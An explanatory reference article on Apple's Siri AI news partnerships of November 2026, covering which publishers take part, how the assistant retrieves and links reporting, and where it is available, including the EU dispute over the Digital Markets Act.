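# Publishers in Apple's Siri AI news partnerships of November 2026

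## What Siri AI is and what Apple announced

Siri AI is Apple's rebuilt digital assistant. It converses with users of iPhones, iPads, Macs and other Apple devices, answers their questions and carries out tasks in apps. Apple announced it in June 2026 and released it to the public that September, but still labelled it a beta, or unfinished version, at the end of November. On 30 November, Apple announced commercial partnerships with news publishers whose reporting Siri AI can use in its answers. The company named 21 of the publishers, including the Associated Press, the BBC and CNN, and said there were many more.

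In *Apple partners with news organisations to expand access to news content*, the German blogger Olma (2026) greeted Apple's news with "better late than never?" and wrote that OpenAI, Google, Perplexity, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic had long been paying publishers for licences.

### The assistant and its release

Apple has shipped an assistant called Siri since 2011, and people mostly used it for short spoken commands. According to Near Media's *Is Apple's Siri Sherlocking Google Search?*, Apple had built knowledge graphs, which are structured stores of facts, for subjects such as sports scores, films, share prices, weather and news. Siri answered factual questions from these and used ChatGPT or Google Search for the rest.

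By September 2025 Apple was working on something broader. Bloomberg's *Apple Planning AI Web Search Tool for Siri to Rival OpenAI* (2025) cites people with knowledge of the matter who described a web search system for Siri, known internally as World Knowledge Answers, that Apple hoped to release the following spring. Apple did not release it that spring. eWeek's *WWDC26* (2026) notes that the new assistant had been delayed repeatedly by the time Apple presented it.

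On 8 June 2026, Apple (2026) introduced Siri AI as an entirely new version of Siri that can hold a conversation and take follow-up questions. Much of what it does concerns the user's own affairs, such as finding a hotel confirmation number in an old email or answering a question about whatever is on the screen. News falls under a different ability, which Apple calls broad world knowledge. A world knowledge response answers a general question about the world. Apple's examples in June were when and where to see the next solar eclipse and when a musician is coming to town. Siri AI depends on Apple Intelligence, the company's name for the AI features in its devices, so it works only on hardware that supports them.

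Developers could test the assistant from the day of the announcement. Apple released it to the public on 14 September, announcing in its online newsroom that Siri AI "is here". It worked only in English at first. On 26 October, Apple announced more languages in a second newsroom post. *Siri AI Adds Languages* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the list: French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish.

*Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a review by Federico Viticci of the site MacStories, written before the publishers' deals. Viticci liked Siri AI's speed and brevity on simple questions, such as an actor's age or the meaning of a word, but thought its underlying models were weaker than the competition for anything harder.

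Apple and Google confirmed the connection with Gemini, Google's family of AI models, in a joint statement on 12 January 2026. They said that the next generation of Apple Foundation Models, the models behind Apple Intelligence, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" and would help power a more personalized Siri (Google, 2026).

It is less clear how much of Gemini ended up in Siri AI. Apple and Google have used the phrase "based on Gemini", but neither has gone as far as saying that Siri AI is Gemini. Craig Federighi, who runs software engineering at Apple, told reporters in June that "the amount of the Google Assistant we use is none". His denial covers Google's app, the models Google deploys to its own customers and Google Search, but not everything that "based on" might mean. In the same talk, reported in 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with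 Google for Siri AI*, Apple's vice president of AI, Amar Subramanya, said that Apple had trained four of its five new models on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) calls this distillation, in which one model learns from the answers of another. Subramanya did not describe the fifth and most capable model in this way, but said that its quality was similar to that of Gemini's frontier models and that it runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud.

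### How an assistant answers a question about the news

An assistant uses a large language model to compose its answers. Engineers train this model on an enormous body of text, adjusting its internal numbers, often billions of them, until it predicts the text well. Training stops at some date, and the finished model contains nothing from articles published later. If a user asks about yesterday's election, the model alone will produce outdated or made-up information, so an assistant that has to deal with current events must look things up.

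Suppose a user asks Siri AI who won that election. Software on the device, which Apple calls the System Orchestrator, sends the request to a suitable model, either on the device or, for harder questions, on a server. Because the question concerns current events, the system also consults Apple's World Knowledge Service, an information source that Federighi said the company had built over many years. The service is not based on Google Search. The model then writes an answer using the retrieved material, and Siri AI displays it with links to pages that Apple says the assistant referenced.

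Some of that material comes from Apple's web crawler, a program that visits websites and copies their pages into an index. Search Engine Journal reported that Apple tells website owners in its guidance that it may use crawled pages to "provide additional context and up-to-date content" when its models generate output, such as answers to world knowledge questions in Siri.

Lookup lets the system give a current answer, but that answer can still be wrong. The system can fetch the wrong page or an outdated one, and the model can misstate what a correct page says. Apple has had trouble with the second kind of error. An iOS 18 feature that condensed notifications, including those from news apps, produced false headlines that misled users, even though the publisher's own words were already on the phone. MacRumors' *Apple in Talks to Pay Publishers for News Content* (2026) recalls that Apple withdrew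 the news summaries for more than a year.

Training on an article and looking it up are different uses, and a publisher can permit one without the other. In training, the text helps to set the model's internal numbers. It is then hard to tell which articles contributed to an answer, and later corrections to an article do not reach the model. In lookup, the article stays outside the model, and the system fetches it when it is relevant to a question. The publisher can correct the article or take it down, and the assistant can link to it. Its uses can also be counted, which matters for any scheme that pays by use.

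Apple's controls for websites also separate model training from AI answers. According to Search Engine Journal, a site that blocks the crawler label Applebot-Extended opts out of model training, while a "nosnippet" tag keeps a page from serving as context for AI answers. A site can set either control and still appear in Apple's search index. Pages that a publisher has marked as paywalled also stay in the index, but Apple does not use them for answers.

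Siri AI could already read much of the open web, but the crawler's ordinary rules keep paywalled articles out of answers. Several of the publishers Apple named sell subscriptions, and a commercial licence could make their paywalled articles available to Siri AI. Apple has not said that the partnerships work this way.

Apple News, a third use of journalism, is an app in which people read the articles themselves. Its paid tier, Apple News+, has carried publishers' work since 2019. Cult of Mac points out that Apple already pays publishers that take part in Apple News, though MacRumors adds that some were unhappy with their News+ deals and left. A Siri AI answer, by contrast, is new text that a model has written, with links to the publisher's own site or app. Apple did not mention Apple News when it announced the Siri AI partnerships, so an outlet's presence in Apple News is not evidence that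 it has a Siri AI agreement.

### The announcement of 30 November 2026

Apple announced "commercial partnerships with a broad range of news publishers" in a short newsroom post, which the press-release service WebWire carries in full. Apple said the publishers' "past and real-time reporting" would go into Siri AI's broad world knowledge responses. A partner publisher is a company with such an agreement, and partner reporting is the journalism that Siri AI may use under it.

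Apple's post introduced its 21 names with "such as" and ended the list with "many more", so an outlet that isn't listed may still have an agreement. Apple also referred to "select" publications, so it is unclear whether every title of a large publishing group is included. The arrangement covers archives, since Apple mentioned "past" reporting, but Apple did not say how far back they go. Apple's commitment concerns world knowledge responses, and it did not say that Siri AI would use partner reporting when searching a user's messages or acting inside an app.

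Apple said it would sign more global and regional publishers as Siri AI reaches more countries, to deliver "locally relevant news content". It did not name any candidates or give a timetable.

The word "commercial" in Apple's post implies some kind of payment, but Apple gave no amount or formula, either for the whole program or for any single publisher. It also didn't state how long the contracts run. Journalists had been reporting talks about paying publishers since August, based on their own sources.

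Apple also did not give a start date for each outlet. Its post says that reporting "will be integrated" into answers, and a few lines later that the partnerships "allow" Siri AI to refer to up-to-date news sources, which could describe a service already running or one about to begin. The Associated Press announced that its news was already available in a release the same day, titled *AP news is now available through Siri AI*. For an outlet that has made no such statement, a place on Apple's list shows that it has an agreement, but not that its articles could appear in an answer on 30 November.

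Apple's post does not mention training rights, meaning permission to use articles to build a model. Olma took the wording to describe retrieval and found nothing in it about model training or a share of revenue. That is a fair reading, since everything Apple describes happens when a user asks a question, but it is an inference from what the post leaves out. In its research account of the new models, Apple lists "data licensed or purchased from third parties" among its training material, without naming the sellers, and says that it respects web publishers' right to opt out. Some publishers have granted other technology companies licences that cover training, according to Cult of Mac. Whether any partner publisher has granted Apple such a licence is not public.

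Apple said that the partnerships would help make responses "even more timely and accurate", but gave no measurement of either quality. In tests described in the research account, Apple's in-house graders compared the main server model with its 2025 predecessor on general text requests. They preferred the new model's response on 64.7 percent of requests and the old model's on 8.7 percent. The graders assessed truthfulness among other things, but the account reports no separate score for questions about the news, and the tests took place months before Apple announced the partnerships.

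## Which publishers take part

Twelve of the 21 publishers that Apple named are American, three are British and three are Canadian. Australia, New Zealand and South Korea have one each. News stories about the announcement often shorten the list. Reuters' *Apple Taps News Publishers to Power Responses From Siri AI* (2026), for example, mentions eight and leaves out all three Canadian companies, so Apple's own list is the better place to check whether a publisher takes part.

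| Publisher | Country | Kind of outlet |
|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | United States | Not-for-profit news agency |
| The Atlantic | United States | Magazine |
| Axios | United States | News site and newsletters |
| CNN | United States | Television news channel and site |
| Condé Nast | United States | Magazine group |
| Hearst | United States | Group with magazines, newspapers and television stations |
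| Los Angeles Times | United States | City newspaper |
| Newsmax | United States | Conservative television news channel and site |
| People Inc. | United States | Group of magazines and lifestyle sites |
| Sports Illustrated | United States | Sports magazine and site |
| The Washington Post | United States | Newspaper |
| USA TODAY Co. | United States | Newspaper group, national and local |
| BBC | United Kingdom | Public broadcaster |
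| The Guardian | United Kingdom | National newspaper |
| Telegraph | United Kingdom | National newspaper |
| The Globe and Mail | Canada | National newspaper |
| Postmedia | Canada | Newspaper group |
| Toronto Star | Canada | City newspaper |
| Australian Broadcasting Corporation | Australia | Public broadcaster |
| RNZ (Radio New Zealand) | New Zealand | Public broadcaster |
| The Chosun Daily | South Korea | National newspaper |

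The Korean business daily Edaily put the number at 25 in its headline, *"시리야, 오늘 뉴스 뭐야?"…애플, 언론사 25곳과 손잡았다* (2026), probably because it added four local USA TODAY Co. papers that Apple also named to the 21 publishers. Welch (2026), in *Apple Partners With CNN, Associated Press on Siri AI Push*, wrote "at least 21", which is the safest wording because Apple said there were more.

A few of the names are easy to confuse with others. The Australian Broadcasting Corporation calls itself the ABC but is unrelated to ABC News, the American network, which Apple did not name. The Telegraph is the London paper, not Sydney's Daily Telegraph. The Chosun Daily is the English name of the Chosun Ilbo, one of South Korea's largest newspapers, and KMUG's *Apple, 파트너십을 통해 Siri AI가 응답에 활용할 수 있는 뉴스 콘텐츠의 범위* (2026) lists the partner under its Korean name, 조선일보. The paper has Korean and English editions, and Apple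 has not said whether Siri AI can use one or both.

### How to check a title

If Apple named the outlet itself, as it did The Guardian and The Tennessean, the outlet takes part. The only open questions are how much of its work the agreement covers and from what date.

A publication that Apple did not name may still belong to a partner, because five of the 21 partners are groups with many titles: Condé Nast, Hearst, People Inc., Postmedia and USA TODAY Co. Apple's announcement does not name any of Condé Nast's magazines, such as Wired and The New Yorker. Condé Nast's other titles include Vogue, Vanity Fair, GQ, Glamour and the technology site Ars Technica, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wants to Partner With Major Publishers to Train AI* (2023). The same article lists the magazines and sites that the American company IAC owned at the time, including People, Entertainment Weekly, Better Homes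 & Gardens, Real Simple, Martha Stewart Living, Serious Eats and The Spruce. IAC's publishing business, Dotdash Meredith, took the name People Inc. in 2025, so a recipe site such as Serious Eats belongs to an Apple partner.

Ownership information has to be current because papers are sold. The Observer, for decades the Sunday sister of The Guardian, was sold to Tortoise Media in 2025, so The Guardian's place on the list no longer shows whether The Observer takes part. The Austin American-Statesman moved the same year from Gannett, now USA TODAY Co., to Hearst. Both companies are partners, but they have different contracts.

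Apple's naming of a company suggests that the titles it owns take part, but not that its parent's other businesses do. Condé Nast belongs to Advance, an American family company that also owns local news sites, including NJ.com and Cleveland.com. Apple named Condé Nast and not Advance, so those sites are no more likely to be partners than any others. Similarly, The Globe and Mail's inclusion does not imply that Reuters is a partner, even though Woodbridge, the holding company of Canada's Thomson family, owns the newspaper and controls the news agency's owner.

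CNN Brasil and CNN Portugal use the CNN name under licence, but other companies run them. An agreement between Apple and CNN would not necessarily cover either.

Even when a title clearly belongs to a participating group, it is not certain to be covered, because Apple spoke only of "select" publications and has not published a list of covered titles for any group. The New Yorker is probably included, as one of Condé Nast's best-known news titles, but it would be wrong to report that as fact. Coverage is less certain for titles that carry little news, because a group might license everything it has or only the parts that help answer questions about current events. Thesis9's *Why Is Apple Paying News Publishers for Siri AI?* (2026) also lists the covered content among the unanswered questions, including whether an agreement covers full archives, live news or particular sections.

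A statement from an outlet or its owner can establish whether the outlet takes part. The Associated Press made one on 30 November, and CNN has also commented publicly on its agreement. As of 1 December, Thesis9 had found no statements from the three British publishers, but their inclusion on Apple's list is enough evidence that they take part. For a title that Apple did not name, a useful statement would mention Siri AI specifically, since many publishers have older agreements with Apple for the Apple News app. It would also say which of the owner's titles the agreement covers.

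If all three checks fail, it is still unknown whether the outlet takes part. Apple's list ends with "many more, with additional publishers to come", which covers both publishers that have signed but were not named and publishers that have yet to sign. Nobody outside Apple can tell from the announcement whether an unnamed outlet is in the first group, the second or neither. Only a denial from the outlet or from Apple would establish that it does not take part.

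A link in a Siri AI answer is not evidence that the outlet has an agreement with Apple, because the assistant can use the open web. In *Apple will pay publishers to feature news in Siri AI answers*, Scire (2026) asked it for news around Boston on the day of the announcement. It linked to the homepages of The Boston Globe and the city's CBS and NBC television stations. Apple had not named any of the three, though one of them may be among its unnamed partners.

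Syndication, the practice of one outlet republishing another's articles, also makes it harder to tell whether an article comes from a partner. Hundreds of newspapers and broadcasters run stories from the Associated Press. An AP story on a local paper's site comes from a partner publisher, but the local paper itself may have no agreement with Apple. In the same test, when Scire asked for the day's top news, one of the two links went to a USA TODAY Co. article on Yahoo News. Readers can check the byline or credit line, as well as the site's address, to find out whether a partner wrote an article.

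### Canada

Apple named three Canadian publishers, as many as it named from Britain: Postmedia, the Toronto Star and The Globe and Mail. Together they own most of Canada's large English-language dailies. Postmedia is the name of a group, while the other two are names of single newspapers.

Postmedia owns the National Post and its business section, the Financial Post. It also owns the main daily in many Canadian cities and, in several of them, the second daily as well:

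- in British Columbia, the Vancouver Sun and The Province;
- in Alberta, the Calgary Herald, the Calgary Sun, the Edmonton Journal and the Edmonton Sun;
- in Saskatchewan, the Regina Leader-Post and the Saskatoon StarPhoenix;
- in Ontario, the Toronto Sun, the Ottawa Citizen, the Ottawa Sun, the London Free Press and the Windsor Star;
- in Quebec, the Montreal Gazette, which publishes in English.

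In 2024 Postmedia bought most of the Atlantic provinces' dailies, including The Chronicle Herald in Halifax, The Telegram in St. John's and The Guardian in Charlottetown. The Charlottetown paper has no connection with the British Guardian on Apple's list. Postmedia sold the Winnipeg Sun the same year, though the paper still shares the Sun name with the group's other Suns.

Apple did not name any of these titles. Postmedia, which owns the Calgary Herald, has an agreement with Apple, so the Herald's reporting may well be available to Siri AI. It is not public whether the agreement covers every Postmedia paper, including the small community weeklies.

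Apple named the Toronto Star, not its parent company, Torstar. Torstar also owns The Hamilton Spectator, the Waterloo Region Record, the Peterborough Examiner and three dailies in the Niagara region: the St. Catharines Standard, the Niagara Falls Review and the Welland Tribune. Taken literally, Apple's wording covers only the Star. The name might stand for the whole company, but it is safest to count only the Star as a participant until Torstar or Apple says more. The papers also share articles, so a story by a Star reporter can appear on the Spectator's site.

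The Toronto Star is on the list by name. The only basis for including the Toronto Sun is that its owner, Postmedia, is on the list.

Apple named no French-language publisher in Canada, although Siri AI supports French. La Presse, Le Devoir, Le Journal de Montréal and Le Soleil are all missing, and the Montreal Gazette is the only large Quebec daily whose owner is on the list. Apple named the public broadcasters of Britain, Australia and New Zealand, but not Canada's, which operates as CBC in English and Radio-Canada in French. It also didn't name The Canadian Press, the national news agency, or the private television networks CTV and Global. Any of these organizations could be among the unnamed partners.

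### Local newspapers in the United States

USA TODAY Co. is the only group for which Apple gave examples of local titles. Apple named The Arizona Republic in Phoenix, The Detroit News, The Indianapolis Star and The Tennessean in Nashville. These four are a small part of the company's holdings. It had more than 200 local publications across the United States when it was called Gannett, the name it used until November 2025.

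Apple introduced the four with "such as", so they are not the full set, and a paper's omission is little evidence that it isn't taking part. USA TODAY Co. owns both of Detroit's large dailies, but Apple named The Detroit News, which the company acquired only recently, and left out the Detroit Free Press, which it has owned since 2005. Other large papers in the group that Apple left out include the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel, The Columbus Dispatch, The Cincinnati Enquirer, the Louisville Courier Journal and The Des Moines Register. Apple said that local publications of this company take part, so all of these papers are more likely to be included than a paper whose owner Apple did not name, though they are less certain than the four.

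As of 2025 the company also owned Newsquest, a large publisher of local papers in Britain, including The Herald in Glasgow and The Northern Echo. Apple did not mention Newsquest, and all its examples are American.

Hearst's participation is harder to judge because Apple named only "Hearst", and the agreement could cover its magazines, newspapers, television stations or any combination of them. The magazines include Cosmopolitan, Esquire and Good Housekeeping. The newspapers include the San Francisco Chronicle, the Houston Chronicle, the San Antonio Express-News, the Times Union in Albany, several papers in Connecticut and, since 2025, The Dallas Morning News. A separate division runs television stations in more than two dozen American cities. Hearst's October 2024 deal with OpenAI covered more than 20 magazines and more than 40 newspapers, according to the two companies. That shows Hearst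 has been willing to license its newspapers to an AI company, but the Apple agreement is a separate contract and may not include them.

Among the other partners, the Los Angeles Times and The Washington Post also cover their own regions, and Axios publishes newsletters for a number of American cities. But Apple did not name large parts of the local press, including the newspaper chains McClatchy, Lee Enterprises and MediaNews Group, and big independent papers such as The Philadelphia Inquirer, The Seattle Times and The Boston Globe.

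Some partner publishers have newsrooms in or near Boston. Hearst owns WCVB, the local ABC station, Axios has a Boston newsletter, and USA TODAY Co. owns The Patriot Ledger in nearby Quincy. But the three links in the answer Scire got about Boston went to other outlets, so Siri AI won't necessarily link to a partner that covers the city in question. This was a single question on the day of the announcement, and Apple may not yet have connected every partner.

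Voorhees, a small publisher, worries in *Siri AI Is Getting Better at the News* that such deals "are reserved for the largest publications" and may take more visitors away from the web. The publishers Apple named fit that description, since even the four local papers belong to one of the biggest newspaper groups in the country. The unnamed partners might be smaller, because Apple had an obvious reason to name its most famous partners first.

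### Notable absences and later additions

The New York Times is the most conspicuous absence from Apple's list, which Thesis9 credits India Today with pointing out. The list also omits The Athletic, the sports site the Times owns. Neither Apple nor the Times appears to have given a reason. The list alone does not show whether the two held talks, whether talks failed or whether the Times is among the partners Apple did not name.

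Also missing are the Financial Times, The Economist, Bloomberg and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, the New York Post, The Times of London and The Australian. Apple named several general newspapers, so the most visible gap is in specialist business reporting. It named the Associated Press but not the news agencies Reuters or Agence France-Presse. It also named the American broadcasters CNN and Newsmax, but not NBC News, CBS News, ABC News, Fox News, NPR or PBS.

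In December 2023 MacRumors, citing The New York Times, reported that Apple had approached Condé Nast, NBC News and IAC about licensing their articles to train AI models. Condé Nast and IAC's former Dotdash Meredith business, now People Inc., are on the 2026 list, but NBC News is not. The earlier talks concerned a different use of the articles, so they are weak evidence about who would sign this time.

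Twenty of the 21 publishers come from countries where English is the main language or, in Canada's case, one of two official languages. The only exception is The Chosun Daily. Apple named no publisher from the European Union, Africa, India, Japan, Brazil or Mexico, although Siri AI works in French, Spanish, Portuguese and Japanese. Some of the partners also publish in other languages. The BBC, for example, has news services in Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean, but Apple has not said whether the BBC's agreement covers them.

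Between 30 November and 5 December, no publisher outside the 21 appears to have announced an agreement, and Apple does not appear to have added any names. Scire describes the 21 as a first group, and Apple has promised more. An outlet that announces an agreement in the coming weeks could have signed after the launch or been one of the "many more" from the beginning, so the date of the announcement alone won't show when it joined.

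## Languages, countries and devices where partner reporting can appear

Partner reporting reaches readers only through Siri AI, so it can appear only where the assistant itself works. Apple ended its announcement of 30 November with a list of conditions for using Siri AI. They come to six checks, which a user can go through in order:

1. The device supports Apple Intelligence.
2. It runs version 27.2 or later of iOS, iPadOS, macOS, watchOS or visionOS, the systems of the iPhone, iPad, Mac, Apple Watch and Vision Pro headset.
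3. Its language is English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese or Spanish.
4. The user is at least 13 years old.
5. Apple offers Siri AI on that kind of device in the user's region.
6. The user has not reached the daily usage limit.

Apple published no separate conditions for partner reporting. Passing all six checks makes a partner's article eligible to appear in an answer but doesn't guarantee that it will.

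### Devices and system versions

Apple's support page lists the hardware that supports Apple Intelligence. The last column of the table shows where Apple offers Siri AI in the European Union.

| Device | Models that support Apple Intelligence | Siri AI in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max, iPhone 16 models or later, iPhone Air, iPhone Duo | No |
| iPad | iPad mini with an A17 Pro or A20 Pro chip, other iPads with an M1 chip or later | No |
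| Mac | MacBook Neo, other Macs with an M1 chip or later | Yes |
| Vision Pro | Apple Vision Pro | Yes |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, SE 3, each paired with a supported iPhone | No |

Only two of the four iPhone 15 models qualify, so owners need to know which model they have. A phone that runs iOS 27 doesn't necessarily qualify, because the system also runs on much older models. Apple tested it on an iPhone 11 Pro Max before announcing it in June. Apple Intelligence also uses up to 14 GB of storage on the newest devices and up to 8 GB on most others.

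Washenko (2026) reported in *Apple adds more Siri AI tools in its 27.2 system updates* that Apple released the updates to the public on all its platforms on 26 October. When Apple announced the partnerships five weeks later, on 30 November, nobody needed a developer's test version to meet the second condition. Siri AI was still a beta, though, and Apple's support page points to separate instructions for getting it, so installing the update may not be enough.

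Apple TV does not appear to qualify, because Apple left it out of both the June list of Siri AI devices and the November conditions, even though its system, tvOS, also moved to version 27. A footnote on the support page mentions the Apple TV 4K and HomePod speakers as hubs for some Apple Intelligence features in the Home app, such as descriptions of security-camera video, but this does not show that either can run Siri AI.

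It is unclear whether partner reporting can appear on HomeView. Apple presented the device in October as a way to "enjoy entertainment and manage the home" and put it on sale on 13 November. Apple's post about the news partnerships came out 17 days later and does not mention it. mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026) describes HomeView's unavailability to EU customers as regrettable and predicts that the device, Siri AI and German support will be a big topic there in 2027. That hints at a link between HomeView and Siri AI, but it is a blogger's expectation, and Apple's November list gives no basis for including HomeView.

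### Language settings, age and daily limits

Siri AI supports fewer languages than Apple Intelligence as a whole. Apple Intelligence works in 16 languages (counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately), including German, Italian and Dutch. A phone set to German can have Apple's AI photo editing and mail summaries but not Siri AI.

Apple Intelligence also requires the device and Siri to be set to the same language, so an iPhone set to Italian with Siri set to English does not qualify.

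Apple's November post lists all six languages, including Portuguese, for visionOS 27.2, but its support page leaves Portuguese out of the Apple Intelligence languages for the Vision Pro. The support page describes visionOS 27, so it may be out of date.

Siri AI is not available to users under 13. Apple's post does not explain how a device determines a user's age, though it probably uses the date of birth on the user's Apple Account. The limit applies to the whole assistant, so users under 13 cannot get the news answers separately.

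Daily limits apply to features that rely on models running on servers, and Apple included Siri AI among these features in its November post. In June, it had given only image generation as an example. Apple doesn't say how many questions a person can ask per day. The limit can vary with the complexity of a request, demand on Apple's systems and Apple's own policies, so two people asking about the same election could reach their limits at different points. Apple doesn't say whether a news question counts toward the limit if a model on the device writes the answer.

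Apple plans to sell more access. In June it said that most plans of iCloud+, its paid storage subscription, would include a higher allowance. 9to5Mac reported in September that Lilian Rincon, Apple's head of AI product marketing, had confirmed this. In its November post, Apple says only that expanded access "will be available for a fee in the future". That fee could be the iCloud+ subscription or a separate charge. Apple has given no price or date for it, and the post doesn't link it to the news partnerships.

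### The European Union

Siri AI is unavailable in the EU on iOS, iPadOS and watchOS. Apple confirmed in June that EU users would get it on macOS and visionOS, and its November post does not exclude either.

Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) attributes the delay to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that imposes special duties on very large technology companies, which it calls gatekeepers. These duties apply to particular products. For Apple, the European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* lists the App Store, the Safari browser, iOS and iPadOS. Lefebvre (2026) explains in *Siri AI en Europe* that the dispute does not affect the Mac and Vision Pro systems because they are not on this list.

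The Apple Watch system is not on the Commission's list either, but Siri AI on a watch needs a paired iPhone that has Siri AI. On 8 June, Apple promised Siri AI to Apple Watch users in the EU in its main press release but ruled it out in its statement about the DMA. The November post confirms that these users do not get it.

The DMA requires Apple to let other companies' products use the same iOS and iPadOS features that its own products use, so if Siri AI can read a message or operate an app, a competing assistant must be able to do so too. Apple objects that regulators interpret this duty to mean nearly unlimited access for any AI system, including the power to send messages and make purchases without the user's continuing control. It cites research in which attackers hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

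Apple says it offered Trusted System Agent, an intermediary through which other assistants could safely reach the features Siri AI uses. It wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU before phasing in the intermediary over 18 months. The Commission rejected this and Apple's other proposals.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, answered the next day that keeping Siri AI out of the EU was Apple's decision alone. According to AP (2026), he described the 18-month plan as a request for an exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. He added that a police officer would not exempt a driver from the speed limit. The Commission makes the same case on its own page, where it says that competitors' access would be "subject to user consent" and that gatekeepers may take necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of their systems.

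The Commission is right that the DMA does not ban Siri AI. Apple could launch it by giving competitors equivalent access from the first day, but has chosen not to on those terms. Whether that access would be as dangerous as Apple says depends on which safeguards the Commission would accept, which is unclear from the public statements. The Commission did mention user consent, which is hard to reconcile with Apple's description of assistants acting without the user's control.

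The blog post *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* finds Apple's privacy argument a little hollow, because Apple is launching Siri AI on the Mac, which is fairly open and already runs outside AI assistants. The Mac's openness weakens the claim that outside assistants are too dangerous to allow, but it doesn't show that Apple is inconsistent about the law, because the DMA doesn't require Apple to open macOS to them.

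The disputed features involve private data and control over apps, not news. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told the French site Numerama that Siri AI builds an index of a user's communications, and warned of what outsiders could do with access to it. Siri AI doesn't need that index to answer a question about an election. mobiFlip argues that Apple could have offered Siri AI in the EU without some of its extras, as Google does with Gemini. But Apple has not released a version limited to general knowledge, so EU iPhones lack partner reporting along with the rest of the assistant.

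Relations between Apple and the EU have warmed since June, when Apple accused regulators of refusing to "engage constructively". Euronext's *EU says it held constructive talks* quotes the Commission confirming a July call between its executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen and Apple's Tim Cook, and describing it as constructive. By 30 November, Apple was also calling its work with the EU constructive. mobiFlip reports that the journalist Malte Kirchner heard at an Apple event in October that the outlook was better than Apple's footnote suggested. It also guesses that Siri AI will reach EU iPhones with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027, though Apple has announced no date.

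### Mainland China

In June, Apple said that Siri AI would not be available in China while it worked through regulatory requirements, and it still says the same of new Apple Intelligence features on its support page. The November post does not mention China.

According to the support page, Apple Intelligence does not currently work on supported devices bought in mainland China. On a device bought elsewhere, it stops working only if the user is in mainland China and has an Apple Account registered there. A Canadian visiting Shanghai with a phone bought in Toronto and a Canadian account would therefore keep Apple Intelligence. These rules do not mention Siri AI by name, so it is less certain that the visitor would also keep the assistant.

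The rules cover only mainland China, not Hong Kong or Taiwan. But Siri AI does not support Chinese, so a user in either place would have to set the device to one of the six supported languages.

### The language of the assistant and the language of the news

People can use Siri AI in six languages, including French. Apple has not published a list of the languages or countries in which partner reporting is available, so any claim that Siri AI offers it in French is a guess.

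Nearly all the named publishers work in English, and none works mainly in French, Japanese, Portuguese or Spanish. The BBC and a few others have smaller operations in those languages, such as CNN's and the Associated Press's Spanish services, or Condé Nast's Vogue France and Vogue Japan, but it is uncertain whether the publishers' agreements cover these operations.

Even without a French publisher among the partners, Siri AI could answer a question in French from a story in The Globe and Mail and link to the English original, because a language model can read an article in English and write about it in French. It could also use a French page from the open web. Apple has not explained how Siri AI chooses between the two.

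Readers cannot infer from a publisher's home country where its work can appear. Apple promised reporting "from select news publications across the globe" and did not limit any publisher to its home market. An individual contract could still do so, since publishers often license their work country by country.

It is unclear whether Apple's agreement with The Chosun Daily covers the Korean edition, because an English announcement would use the same name for either edition. KMUG uses the Korean name, but a translator would probably have done so in both cases. Siri AI works in Korean and Apple has promised locally relevant news, so it would be odd for the agreement to leave out the Korean edition. If it covers only the English edition, none of the publishers Apple named is certain to supply journalism in any other language.

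### Four cases

Siri AI works on an iPhone in Toronto set to French if the phone is a supported model with iOS 27.2, Siri is also set to French, and the user is old enough. Canada is not among the places Apple excludes. Partner reporting may appear, but Apple has not confirmed it for French, and all three Canadian publishers on the list work in English. The user could switch both the phone and Siri to English to use the assistant in those publishers' language.

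Even the newest iPhone in Paris fails the fifth check, because Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iOS in the EU. French is a supported language, so switching to English won't help, and neither will a later update until Apple lifts the restriction. Other Apple Intelligence features still work. Apple says Apple Intelligence keeps working when users travel, but it doesn't say whether that includes Siri AI, so it is unclear whether a Canadian visitor could use it on an iPhone in Paris.

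Siri AI is available on Macs in the EU, so a user in Berlin can run it on a MacBook Neo or a Mac with an M1 chip or later, using macOS 27.2. It doesn't work in German, which was still missing when the October update came out, as Nicolas (2026) noted in *Siri AI*. If the user sets both the Mac and Siri to English, Siri AI works and partner reporting can appear. Siri AI is still unavailable on the same user's iPhone, even with the same settings.

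The EU restriction does not apply to an iPhone in London, but whether the phone can show partner reporting depends on its iOS version. On iOS 26, it has no Siri AI and so cannot show partner reporting. On the first release of iOS 27, it can have Siri AI in English, which Apple has offered since 14 September, but not in the five languages added in 27.2. It is unknown whether those English answers can include partner reporting. Apple's November post gives 27.2 as the minimum version, but Apple may add the news sources on its servers, in which case the earlier release could receive them too.

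## How partner reporting is used and linked in an answer

Apple wrote in its November post that Siri AI's responses "include links to the sources referenced to generate the answer". These links are supposed to open on the publisher's site or in its app. A user who asks about flooding in British Columbia might get a few sentences written by Siri AI and a link to an article in The Globe and Mail.

Apple did not say whether Siri AI will name the outlet in the text of the answer, mark partner publishers differently from other websites, or let readers past the paywall to linked articles. Links are of little use to someone who only hears the answer. Search Engine Journal notes that the Siri app syncs conversations across a user's devices, so users should be able to open a spoken answer later and look for its links.

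### Source links before the partnerships

Siri AI was linking to sources months before Apple announced the deals. Apple changed its guidance for website owners on 8 June, the day it introduced the assistant, as Search Engine Roundtable reported. Apple says in that guidance that answers to world knowledge questions "may include links to sources and websites used to help generate the answer". In iDrop News' *Siri Finally Grows Up*, a reviewer describes asking the test version in June about biblical references, accounting principles and cameos in 1990s sitcoms, and getting accurate answers with source links. The questions were easy, and none was about the news.

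Apple said in June that responses "may include" links. Search Engine Journal found no other mention of source links in Apple's June announcements and noted that Apple had not explained when or how often links would appear. In November, Apple said that responses "include" links, but the one published trial from the day of the announcement fits the June wording better.

The deals were meant to improve the material Siri uses to answer questions. Voorhees, who tested the new Mac system over the summer, noticed gaps in Siri's knowledge of current events and expects the partners' reporting to help fill them.

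### Nieman Lab's trial of 30 November

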